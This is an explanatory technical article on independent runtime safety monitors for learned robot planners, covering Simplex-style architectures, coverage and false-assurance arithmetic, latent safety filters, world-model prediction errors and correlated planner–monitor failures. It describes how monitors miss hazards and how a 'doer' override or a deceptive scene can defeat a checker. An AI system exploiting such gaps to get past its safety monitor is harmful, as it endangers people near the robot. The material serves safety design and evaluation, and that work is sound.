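# Independent runtime safety monitors for learned robot planners

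## The planner's prediction, the monitor's verdict and the outcome

A learned robot planner is a trained model that chooses what a robot does next. Its output may be a list of steps in words, a path for an arm to follow, or a stream of motor commands. A runtime safety monitor checks those choices while the robot works and can block them. The monitor is independent if it is separate from the planner, but the separation can be partial. For example, a monitor with its own software may still use the planner's cameras or run on the same computer.

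*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) notes that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Most planners screen their own proposed actions, so the mistakes that reach the motors are mostly actions the planner predicted were safe. A monitor is useful mainly for catching these mistakes. In the worst case, the planner predicts that an action is safe, the monitor approves it, and the action injures someone.

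### One turn of the control cycle

When a robot tries to put a mug on a shelf, its cameras and joint sensors measure the scene and the robot's own body. The planner uses these observations to propose an action, such as closing the gripper and lifting, and may also predict what the action will do. A controller turns the action into motor commands, the arm moves, and new observations show what happened to the mug. Then the cycle repeats. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robotics, treats the prediction step as optional because a model can map observations to actions without forecasting.

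A language model may take seconds to plan, but the robot's arm needs new commands many times a second. Many planners therefore use action chunks, which are short sequences of commands that the planner proposes all at once. For example, the model π0 predicts 50 actions at a time, and the robot executes 16 or 25 of them (0.8 or 0.5 seconds of motion) before the model plans again. During that time, new observations do not change the commands unless something interrupts them. If the model takes 100 milliseconds to compute and the actions are 20 milliseconds apart, the twenty-fifth action is based on an observation that is 580 milliseconds old.

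A monitor can run at three points in this cycle. It can check the plan before the robot starts, for example by rejecting a step that sends the robot into a room where someone is standing. This leaves plenty of time, but the exact motion does not exist yet. It can check the motion just before the robot commits to it, when it can test the trajectory against obstacles or a forecast of its effects. Or it can watch during execution, when it has evidence of what is going wrong but very little time to act.

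These points complement each other because a sound plan can go wrong partway through. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore assigns predictive checks to screen actions before commitment and an independent runtime monitor to constrain or stop commands as they reach the robot, with a separate emergency stop as a backup to both. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes working examples. ROSClaw checks each call to a physical robot against velocity limits and a list of permitted interfaces, and blocks invalid calls. DynaHarness checks the running skill twice a second while the controller issues commands twenty times a second, so about ten commands go out between checks.

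A verdict of "unsafe" is of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers write down, for every condition they monitor, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. This is a good first test of a proposed monitor, because a designer who cannot state the deadline does not yet know whether the monitor is fast enough.

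### What counts as a safety prediction

Planners differ in how openly they predict safety, and in some of them the prediction is easy to miss.

A language model can serve as a planner by writing a task plan, such as finding a cup, washing it and putting it on the shelf. In SayCan, an early system of this type, the language model scored how relevant each of the robot's skills was to the instruction, and separately trained value functions estimated whether each skill was feasible in the current situation. A high feasibility value for "pick up the knife" means that the robot will probably succeed in picking up the knife, but doesn't indicate whether it should. Unless the designer also asks the model for a safety judgement, the only safety prediction for a step is its inclusion in the plan. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes two other approaches, in which the language model outputs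 the trajectory itself or writes code that generates the motion. Their output also contains no separate safety prediction unless the designer asks for one.

A vision-language-action model (VLA), such as π0 or OpenVLA, turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot commands. It need not produce a risk estimate that an engineer could inspect, so the action it proposes has to count as its prediction. Training can make unsafe proposals rarer. SafeVLA, for example, penalises unsafe behaviour during training and limits the expected penalty over an episode. But Gao and colleagues note that a limit on an average guarantees nothing about an individual trajectory.

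The third type of planner searches inside a world model, which is a learned model of what will happen if the robot takes a given action. The planner draws up many candidate sequences of actions, predicts the result of each and keeps the best. In a common formulation it looks for the sequence $a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{j}\,\hat r(z_{t+j},a_{t+j})+\gamma^{H}\hat V(z_{t+H})\right].$$

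Here $z$ is the model's internal description of the situation, $\hat r$ is the reward it predicts for each step, $\hat V$ is its estimate of the reward beyond the horizon of $H$ steps, and $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards. The planner explicitly accounts for harm only if the designer put a penalty for it into $\hat r$ or added a separate constraint. In that case, this planner makes the most explicit safety prediction of the three, because it attaches a number to a predicted future that anyone can later compare with the real one. Otherwise, a high score means only that the model predicts the task will go well.

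Real robots often combine these types. A language model hands each step to a VLA or a conventional motion planner, then takes control back when the step ends. *Towards Agentic Robots* reports that on the EBench benchmark, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra averaged 46.7% success over 26 simulated tasks when it gave the robot waypoints directly, and 52.4% with the VLA π0.5 added. A monitor for a combined system must handle several safety predictions at once, and they may disagree.

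### Where the pattern comes from

The idea of putting a simple trusted component in charge of a complicated untrusted one is older than robot learning. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described the Simplex architecture from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. It was meant for factories whose operators dared not update their control software, because one bad update could halt the plant. The usual protection, having several computers vote on each output, did not help. If engineers upgraded only a minority of the computers, the new software was outvoted and had no effect. If they upgraded a majority and the new software had a bug, the system failed.

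Simplex runs the new software and evaluates it by the state of the physical plant. Sha and colleagues divide the possible states into operational states, in which the system does its work, mishap states, which involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. The new software communicates with the outside only through a trusted safety unit, which can therefore keep the system in a safe state. In a demonstration with an inverted pendulum, they invited audience members to insert any bugs they liked into the controller, and showed that the balancing could get better but not worse.

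Aviation took up the idea as run-time assurance. Certifying flight software normally requires evidence about how its makers developed it, and for a complex or learning algorithm that evidence may be impossible to produce. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the architecture as it stood while the standard was under revision. A safety monitor continuously evaluates the aircraft, the untrusted "complex function", or both. When it detects misbehaviour, it commands a switch, which hands control to a recovery function that keeps the aircraft in a safe state. The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the complex function's job would have demanded. For every condition in which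 the aircraft may operate there must be both a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery function that can deal with it; otherwise the designer must rule that condition out. (Nagarajan and colleagues call this "coverage". The word has a different meaning below.)

Work on self-driving cars arrived at much the same structure. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) proposed a monitor/actuator pair that separates the most complex autonomy functions from simpler safety functions. Such a pair is also called a doer and checker. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (2019), taken from a longer paper by Koopman, Kane and Black, describes a common way to undermine this design. A simple checker is cautious and may keep such a wide buffer around every obstacle that it refuses an alley the car would just fit through. Designers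 get impatient and let the doer override the checker when the doer is confident, which allows a faulty doer to declare an unsafe action safe. To find such flaws, Koopman, Kane and Black suggest assuming that the doer knows the whole design and tries to cause the worst harm it can. If it could succeed, the doer is relevant to safety and needs the same rigour as the checker.

A project on self-driving cars at MIT CSAIL gives the classic reason for making the checker simpler than the planner, which is that finding a solution is much harder than checking one. The argument is good for questions of geometry, such as whether a path stays clear of known obstacles. It is weaker for a household robot holding a bottle of cleaning fluid over a bucket. To see that the mixture is dangerous, a checker has to recognise the liquids and know some chemistry, which is about as hard as planning the task. For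 such hazards, designers turn to learned checkers, including vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. These can detect more kinds of hazard than a speed limit check can, but they give up much of the simplicity that Simplex relied on.

### Counting what gets through

A monitor can also make mistakes, and the obvious way to count them is misleading. Suppose a planner proposes 10,000 actions, 200 of them unsafe, and applies its own safety estimate to each. It rejects 140 of the unsafe actions and passes the other 60, along with 8,940 safe ones. An independent monitor then judges the same actions.

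| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner rejects | 140 | 860 |
| Planner passes, monitor flags | 45 | 447 |
| Planner and monitor both pass | 15 | 8,493 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |

The monitor would flag 180 of the 200 unsafe actions if it were run on all of them. Its coverage, the share of unsafe actions that it flags, is 90%, and its miss rate is 10%. However, the planner had already rejected 135 of those 180. The monitor flags 45 of the 60 unsafe actions that the planner predicted to be safe, so its conditional coverage is 75%. This is lower than its overall coverage because the monitor often misses the same unsafe actions that the planner misses.

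The false-alarm rate is the share of safe actions that the monitor flags, here 5%. The planner passed 8,940 safe actions, so the monitor raises 447 false alarms. Because safe actions are so common, there are about ten false alarms for every genuine one, which builds pressure for an override.

What remains is the risk after a pass, the share of actions passed by both planner and monitor that prove unsafe. If the planner passes $U$ unsafe and $S$ safe actions, and the monitor has conditional coverage $c$ and false-alarm rate $f$ on them, then

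$$\text{risk after a pass}=\frac{U(1-c)}{U(1-c)+S(1-f)}=\frac{15}{15+8{,}493}\approx 0.18\%.$$

With the planner's own check alone, the risk would be 60 in 9,000, or 0.67%. The monitor cuts it by nearly three quarters, to 0.18%. At that rate, a robot that executes 10,000 movements a day makes about 18 unsafe ones. An engineer who put the headline coverage of 90% into the formula would expect 6 unsafe actions to get through instead of 15, and would estimate the risk at 0.07%, too low by a factor of two and a half.

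Each of the 15 is a case of false assurance, in which the monitor passed an action that proved unsafe. False assurance can do harm beyond the action itself if people stand closer to the robot or supervise it less because they know it is monitored.

Nobody can fill in such a table just by watching a robot. The robot never executes the actions that the planner rejects, and if the monitor stops an action and nothing bad happens, the alarm may have been false or may have prevented harm. The counts have to come from simulation or from test cases that people have labelled. They are also statistically quite uncertain, because the decisive group has only 60 cases.

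### Danger, failure and unusual input

The table also uses "unsafe" as if it had one agreed meaning. Published monitors check at least three different things, often described in the same words.

Some monitors check whether an action could injure a person or damage something. Others check for task failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), for example, develops monitors that look for inconsistent behaviour and stalled progress, and that need no training examples of failure. Still others check whether the robot's situation differs from those in the planner's training data.

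Task failure, danger and novelty overlap, but none of them implies another. A robot that drops a sponge has failed at its task without causing harm. A robot that sets a full glass of water on a live power strip has succeeded at a dangerous task, and a progress monitor would record steady progress throughout. A new tablecloth may be unusual without affecting the task or its safety. ThriftyDAgger, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help, measures both novelty and risk, but its "risk" is the estimated probability of failing the task. Gao and colleagues warn that it does not replace physical safety mechanisms.

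So a coverage figure must come with the set of actions it covers. A claim that a monitor "catches 90% of failures" may be true of dropped objects but tell a builder nothing about crushed fingers. Success rates can't replace safety measurements either. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, learning algorithms without safety constraints earned high rewards while violating the safety limits. On ManiGuard, a robot manipulation benchmark that *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* covers, success rates in simulation tracked those on real robots, but safety violation rates did not.

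## How actions predicted to be safe turn out unsafe

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. The robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle, so the world model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. A delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop. The small initial error passes through several components, each of which works correctly on the information it has.

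To see where such errors come in, it helps to know how a planner arrives at a safety estimate.

### How a planner computes a safety estimate

One widely studied estimate is the safety value function. It gives each situation a number, which is the worst safety margin the robot will meet from now on if it always takes the best available action. Write $\ell(z)$ for the margin in situation $z$, positive when the situation is safe and negative when it is a failure. Then

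$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the situation that follows action $a$. A situation is only as safe as the present moment or the best available future, whichever is worse.

Suppose a delivery robot is 0.3 metres from the top of a staircase and needs at least 0.5 metres to stop. Its current margin is +0.3, so a simple distance check would pass it. But even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will go 0.2 metres over the edge, so $V=-0.2$ and failure is already unavoidable. If it brakes equally hard from 0.8 metres away, it stops with 0.3 metres to spare, so $V=+0.3$.

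For simple machines with known equations of motion, engineers can calculate $V$ directly with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. A robot that works from camera images has no such equations, so researchers learn $V$ inside a world model. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent, which takes the place of $z$. A classifier trained on recordings labelled safe or failed supplies $\ell$. Reinforcement learning then estimates $V$ by trying out actions in futures the world model predicts, and it also produces a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest $V$.

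The result is a latent safety filter. It checks each action that the task planner proposes and applies the rule

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(\hat z')>\delta\\ a_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat z'$ is the predicted result of the proposed action and $\delta$ is a small buffer. The world model therefore affects the verdict twice. Its predictions shaped $V$ during training, and at run time the filter applies $V$ to a further prediction. If the model is too optimistic about some situation, the value, the check and the fallback can all be wrong in the same direction.

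### Unfamiliar scenes

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show that a world model can predict a safe outcome for an unsafe action when its training data contain no examples of the failure. Their simulated car moves at a fixed speed, can only steer, and must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The training images never showed the car inside the rectangle. Given a series of steering commands that led there, the world model predicted that the car would jump out of the rectangle to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions learns that driving into the rectangle is safe.

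This kind of hallucination is hard to detect from the predicted scene, which looks normal because generative models often produce familiar outputs from unfamiliar inputs. In another experiment with the car, Seo and colleagues trained on 1,000 safe trajectories, none of which entered the failure region. A filter that measured familiarity from the predicted latent alone detected only 56% of the unsafe states, while a filter that used both the latent and the action detected 87%.

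Their own filter, UNISafe, recognised 95%. It uses several networks, each trained to predict the next latent from the current latent and the action. The networks tend to agree on familiar movements and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. UNISafe measures this disagreement, $u$, in a way that leaves out ordinary randomness in the outcome, and treats a large disagreement as a failure in its own right. The margin becomes

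$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

with $\epsilon$ as the threshold and $\kappa$ as a positive scaling factor. Because the new margin goes into the calculation of $V$, the filter steers the robot away from uncertain situations before it reaches them.

Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%. Seo and colleagues set it from held-out recordings so that familiar movements rarely exceed it. This procedure has a statistical guarantee that limits false alarms on familiar data, but not the share of hazards that the filter misses.

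The next test of UNISafe used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. LatentSafe is an earlier filter that ignores uncertainty. The last row shows a version of UNISafe that also counts ordinary randomness as uncertainty.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
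| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, randomness included | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures compared with no filter, but it overrode more than a third of the actions. The variant in the last row avoided slightly more failures, mostly by leaving the task unfinished. In a Jenga test on a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than LatentSafe did.

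One failure in five attempts is still a lot. Seo and colleagues also warn that a familiar situation does not guarantee a correct prediction.

### Familiar scenes with wrong predictions

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) starts from that warning. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a similar simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The car drove into the zone, travelled farther at each step than the model predicted, and hit an obstacle. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed and stayed below its threshold until the collision. Its networks had all been trained on the same data, in which the car never slipped, so they made the same wrong prediction.

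A different safeguard, ACoFi, failed in the same test. It checks whether the value function's estimate is consistent with the target used to train it. But both came from the same mistaken world model and were consistent, so ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car began to slip.

The repair that Cao and Bansal propose compares predictions with what the cameras then show. At each step the filter measures the distance between the latent that the model predicted and the latent that the encoder infers from the new image,

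$$e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert .$$

Recent errors determine a radius $q$. Instead of evaluating only the predicted next situation, the filter searches everything within that radius and uses the worst value it finds:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le q}V(z).$$

The radius grows when a prediction error exceeds it and shrinks when predictions are good. A cap, set from calibration recordings, keeps the search from including situations that make no physical sense. The filter starts at the cap because it has not yet measured any errors. In the slippery zone, the measured error rose sharply, the worst-case value fell, and the fallback steered the car away in time.

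Cao and Bansal also simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. LatentSafe intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, whereas the new filter intervened earlier and the arm finished the task. When the researchers disturbed the model's timing or fed it old images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it repeatedly classed the situation as unfamiliar and often brought the arm to a standstill. The new filter completed the most tasks under these disturbances.

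In the hardware test, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Over 480 runs, the arm replayed recorded successes and failures under four filters and three conditions. In one condition, the world model received camera images ten frames old, a delay of two-thirds of a second at the robot's 15 updates a second. With this delay, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. The search for the worst case raised computing time per step from about 18 milliseconds to 40, still within the 67 available.

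This filter can respond only after a prediction error has occurred. That works when trouble builds up over several steps, as on a slippery floor, but the filter gives no warning if the first wrong prediction coincides with a collision. The method's statistical guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the search radius, not how often the robot causes harm.

### Different situations with the same internal description

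Both repairs rely on the latent containing some information about the hazard, and sometimes it contains none. A world model's encoder keeps the information that helps it make the predictions it was trained for. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations can be equivalent for predicting the task reward but differ in a detail that determines whether an action is safe.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze. Each maze contained one block in a random position. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push dangerous in one scene and safe in the other.

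The world model's latents for the two scenes in each pair were almost identical. A filter trained on those latents treated both scenes the same way every time, rejecting the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepting it in both scenes of the other 116. A more sophisticated classifier could not have done much better, because the latents had lost almost all the information needed to tell the scenes apart.

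Calibration hid the filter's weakness on hazards caused by the block. Mootz and colleagues used conformal calibration, which uses held-out hazards to set the alarm threshold so that the filter accepts only a chosen share of new hazards, provided the new ones resemble the held-out ones. They chose 2%, and the filter accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those the block caused. The overall rate was low because the filter detected walls well. A monitor can therefore meet its target miss rate overall and still miss one kind of hazard many times more often.

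An indistinct latent also makes a filter refuse safe actions. To measure this, Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells and assume that the filter accepts or refuses each cell as a whole. If a cell contains 90 safe actions and one hazard, the filter can refuse the hazard only by refusing all 91. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard, and such a filter must refuse at least that share to refuse every hazard in the data. Real filters can make finer distinctions, so the overlap describes the latent but does not predict the refusal rate.

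They compared three ways of using the safety labels. The first trains a classifier on the finished world model, the second adds the labels to the world model's training, and the third trains a separate encoder on the labels alone.

| Use of the safety labels | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
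| Added to the world model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The separate encoder cut these to 6% and 1%. Adding safety labels to the world model's own training helped very little.

The evidence comes from one maze and one world model. The calibration data consisted of random pushes, so the 2% limit may not hold for pushes that a planner chooses. A separate encoder can recover information that the first encoder discarded, but not information that the camera never captured.

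### Choosing the lowest of many estimates

A planner that picks the action with the lowest predicted risk tends to underestimate that action's risk, even if its predictions are right on average. Suppose a planner considers 100 actions, each with a true collision risk of 5%. Its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The estimates are correct on average, but the lowest of the 100 is typically about two and a half standard deviations below 5%, or near 0%. The planner therefore chooses an action that it predicts has almost no risk, when the true risk is 5%.

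Every candidate in this example is equally dangerous, so the harm comes from acting at all, whichever action the robot chooses. If the robot is programmed to stop unless it finds an action with an estimated risk below 1%, it should always stop here, yet there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 estimates falls below the limit. That chance grows with the number of candidates. With only 10, the lowest estimate would typically be about 2%.

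Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a study of self-driving cars that plan with a world model, prove a general version. Let $J(a)$ be the model's score for candidate $a$, with higher scores better, and $J^*(a)$ its true score. Let $\hat a$ be the candidate that the planner chooses and $a^*$ the one that is really best. If the model's errors average out to zero for every fixed candidate, then

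$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat a)-J^*(\hat a)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[J^*(a^*)-J^*(\hat a)\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

The planner chose $\hat a$, so $J(\hat a)$ is at least as high as $J(a^*)$. The estimate $J(a^*)$ is correct on average, because which candidate is really best doesn't depend on the model's errors. So on average, the planner overrates its choice by at least as much as it loses by not choosing the best candidate. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. In practice, the errors are also largest for actions that are rare in the training data, and the search tends to select the ones that the model overrates.

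Predicted risk can be compared with actual collisions in the SAFER system, which drives in the CARLA simulator. At each decision, SAFER scores 270 candidate manoeuvres, each 1.6 seconds long, and subtracts from each score a penalty for the predicted probability of a collision. In an earlier version, the penalty cut collisions with pedestrians from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 kilometres.

The risk estimate detected nearly all recorded collisions but few of the final system's own. On recordings, it put the probability of a collision above 50% from one second before impact in 95–97% of collisions, and it raised no false alarms when there was no collision. Qu and colleagues also examined 68 collisions that the final system had while moving. In these, the median predicted probability stayed below 2% right up to the impact. In the last 1.6 seconds, the estimate passed 50% at any point in only 4% of the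 collisions with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians.

Part of this gap comes from differences between the tests, since the recorded collisions came from the training data and the model received the exact actions that had led to them. Some gap is also expected because the dangerous actions that pass a planner's own screening are mostly those whose risk it underestimated. A monitor that reused the planner's risk estimate with a 50% threshold would have caught about one collision in twenty.

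The estimate still tended to be higher before collisions than during safe driving. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random collision above a random stretch of safe driving, was 0.89 two seconds before impact and 0.95 just before it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The estimate never reached 4% during safe driving, so a much lower threshold might have given some useful warnings.

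Ordinary validation can miss a model's errors on the actions that a planner selects. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) examines planners that search for actions to which a learned model assigns a high reward. For a task with a drawer, the model was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. For a simulated hopping robot, the correlation was higher on the proposals (0.66) than on the labelled data (0.08). These models estimated reward and not risk, but safety estimates also need testing on the actions that the planner selects.

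A planner can overestimate its return for reasons other than its search. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's predicted return exceeded its actual return by roughly the same amount, which the study attributes to how the value function was trained. Planners that used gradients to search more precisely showed no clear sign of exploiting the model more than planners that sampled at random.

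Some estimates overstate the risk of collision. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) covers planners that keep a calculated collision probability below a fixed limit. Several earlier studies of such planners found far fewer collisions than the limit allowed. A robot that greatly overestimates risk may not move at all. The same paper found no systematic study of whether calculated collision probabilities match real collision rates while the robot is driving, so a builder can't assume the estimates are too high or too low.

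### Hazards that the planner never represents

Many planners don't estimate the hazard at all, unlike those discussed so far, which estimated it wrongly. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on household and workplace tasks, such as putting down a knife when a child is nearby. A planner can complete this task by leaving the knife on the table or putting it in a drawer, but only the drawer keeps it away from the child.

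The DESPITE benchmark contains 12,279 tasks written in a formal planning language. Each task lists the available actions and the relevant facts, such as that a child is near the table. It also contains hidden rules that state when an action is dangerous, such as putting a knife on that table while the child is there. The model has to work out the danger from the facts. A program, rather than another model, then checks whether the plan reaches the goal and whether it breaks any of the hidden rules.

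The main comparison used 1,044 tasks that a panel of models had found difficult. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of them, but it produced workable but dangerous plans for 28.3%. Five models produced workable plans for more than 90% of the tasks, and the share of those plans that were also safe ranged from 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

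Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a model avoids the danger regardless of whether its plan would work. They call this safety intention, and found that the share of tasks completed safely is close to a simple product:

$$\text{safe completion}\approx\text{workable plans}\times\text{safety intention}.$$

Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 26.8 more percentage points of workable plans but only 4.5 more points of safety intention. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. Three proprietary reasoning models scored higher on safety intention, between 71% and 81%. Reasoning alone did not explain the difference, since open models with reasoning stayed below 57%.

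When Zhang and colleagues added 2 to 64 irrelevant actions to the task descriptions, GPT-5 mini's rate of safe plans fell by 22.9 percentage points, though it still produced workable plans almost every time. Real homes offer many more irrelevant actions than a clean test description does.

These models date from November 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were chosen for their difficulty, so the percentages don't describe current planners in ordinary use. The finding that a planner can be competent but unsafe is more durable. A workable plan is no evidence that the planner detected the hazard, and a monitor that checks only whether each step is feasible would pass all the dangerous plans.

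Task scores can also hide harm in robots that move through buildings. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) used their VLN-SAFE benchmark to test six published agents that follow directions in everyday language through simulated homes. An agent succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. Depending on the agent, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful runs included contact with a wall or an obstacle. OmniNav, the agent with the highest success rate, also had the highest share of successful runs with contact.

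The simulator's usual settings had hidden this by letting an agent that walks into a wall slide along it and carry on. With sliding turned off, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, with the largest drop for OmniNav, from 67.5% to 31.4%. Some software detects contact by checking whether the agent has stopped moving. With sliding on, that check classed 78% to 88% of the episodes with contact as contact-free.

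"Contact" here means that the simulator cut a movement short because it would have left the walkable area. The figures don't include force or damage, and the simulated homes contain no moving people, so they measure how often agents run into things but not how often they would hurt someone.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether the agents' own scores predicted a collision within the next three movements. The scores' AUROC ranged from 0.30 to 0.67 on the main set of routes, and the direction of the relationship varied between agents. Simple measurements from outside the planner did much better. Clearance calculated from a depth camera had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and a record of where the robot had already got stuck had one of 0.86 to 0.98. The record can't predict a first contact, but depth-camera clearance still had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.85 at places where the robot had not been stuck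 before.

A guard built from these two measurements blocks risky forward steps, turns the robot towards open space and hands control back to the planner. It does not use the planner's scores. With sliding off, the guard removed 62% to 98% of the colliding steps in the five agents tested on these routes, and success rates rose by 6.9 to 29.3 points, mostly because the agents no longer got stuck. Its remaining errors came mainly from obstacles that the depth measurement missed. For the agent ETP-R1, the guard raised the share of runs that succeeded without any contact from 29% to 39%, and a version with perfect knowledge of the walkable area reached 61%.

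## Choosing how separate the monitor should be

A monitor that reused SAFER's risk estimate would miss the same hazards as the planner, whereas the guard that Pham, Luong and Le built relies on its own distance measurements. Most monitors fall between these two and share some parts with the planner, because a second camera, computer or trained model costs money. A fault in any shared part can make the planner and the monitor fail at once.

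### What the planner and monitor can share

| Shared item | Example of a failure in both |
|---|---|
| Sensors | A dirty lens hides a person's hand from planner and monitor |
| Pretrained weights | Neither recognises a clear glass, because the model they both started from rarely does |
| Internal features | The planner's encoder discards a detail, so the monitor never receives it |
| World model | A wrong forecast makes a dangerous action look safe in both checks |
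| Training data | Neither has seen the hazard, or both have learned the same misleading cue |
| Hazard definitions | A type of harm that is missing from the list counts as safe in both |
| Computer | An overload delays the planner's commands and the monitor's stop signal |
| Supplier | One team misreads a requirement twice, or one update changes both components |

A monitor can therefore be independent in one respect and dependent in another. A VLM from a different company, running on its own computer, may still rely on the planner's camera. The separate safety encoder that Mootz and colleagues trained used the same images as the world model. A deceptive scene can mislead both the planner and the monitor if they share a camera.

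The monitor and the planner can also share the route that carries the monitor's verdict to the robot's brakes, and designers easily overlook this. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines lost power because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one in charge had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit measured the fuel levels and was supposed to warn of low fuel. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit unless both fuel computers had failed, probably because the fuel computers had more sensor data and the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The monitor's warning therefore depended on the state of the system it was monitoring,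 even though the monitor had its own hardware.

### Why separately built components miss the same hazards

Even a planner and monitor with no parts in common will often miss the same hazards. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the planner misses hazard $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the chance that the monitor misses it. If the two misses are independent for that particular hazard, the chance that both miss it is $p(x)\,m(x)$. Averaging over all the hazards that the robot meets gives

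$$P(\text{both miss})=\mathbb{E}[p\,m]=\mathbb{E}[p]\,\mathbb{E}[m]+\mathrm{Cov}(p,m).$$

The covariance is positive when hazards that are hard for the planner also tend to be hard for the monitor. Multiplying the two average miss rates gives the correct probability that both miss a hazard only if the covariance is zero.

In the opening example, the planner missed 60 of 200 hazards (30%) and the monitor missed 20 (10%). Independence predicts that both would miss 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of them, or 6 hazards. The actual count was 15, or 7.5%, so the covariance was 0.045. Differences in difficulty could account for all of it. For example, suppose that 40 of the hazards are hard to see and the other 160 are easy:

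| | Hazards | Planner misses | Monitor misses | Both miss (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 160 | 24 (15%) | 4 (2.5%) | 0.6 |
| Hard to see | 40 | 36 (90%) | 16 (40%) | 14.4 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 20 | 15 |

Within each row, the planner's and monitor's misses are independent. The planner's failures don't cause the monitor's, and the two systems could come from unrelated companies. They miss the same hazards because those hazards are hard for both to detect.

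Shared parts make this worse. If glare blinds a shared camera for a second, both components miss whatever hazard is present, including ones that are normally easy. The misses are then no longer independent for a given hazard, and the joint miss rate rises above the formula. (One can also treat the glare as part of the hazard, in which case it adds to the covariance.)

This analysis comes from research on flight software. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the results vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this works less well than simple multiplication suggests. They define $\theta(x)$ as the share of all the programs that such teams might write that would fail on input $x$. Two programs drawn at random then both fail with probability

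$$\mathbb{E}[\theta]^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

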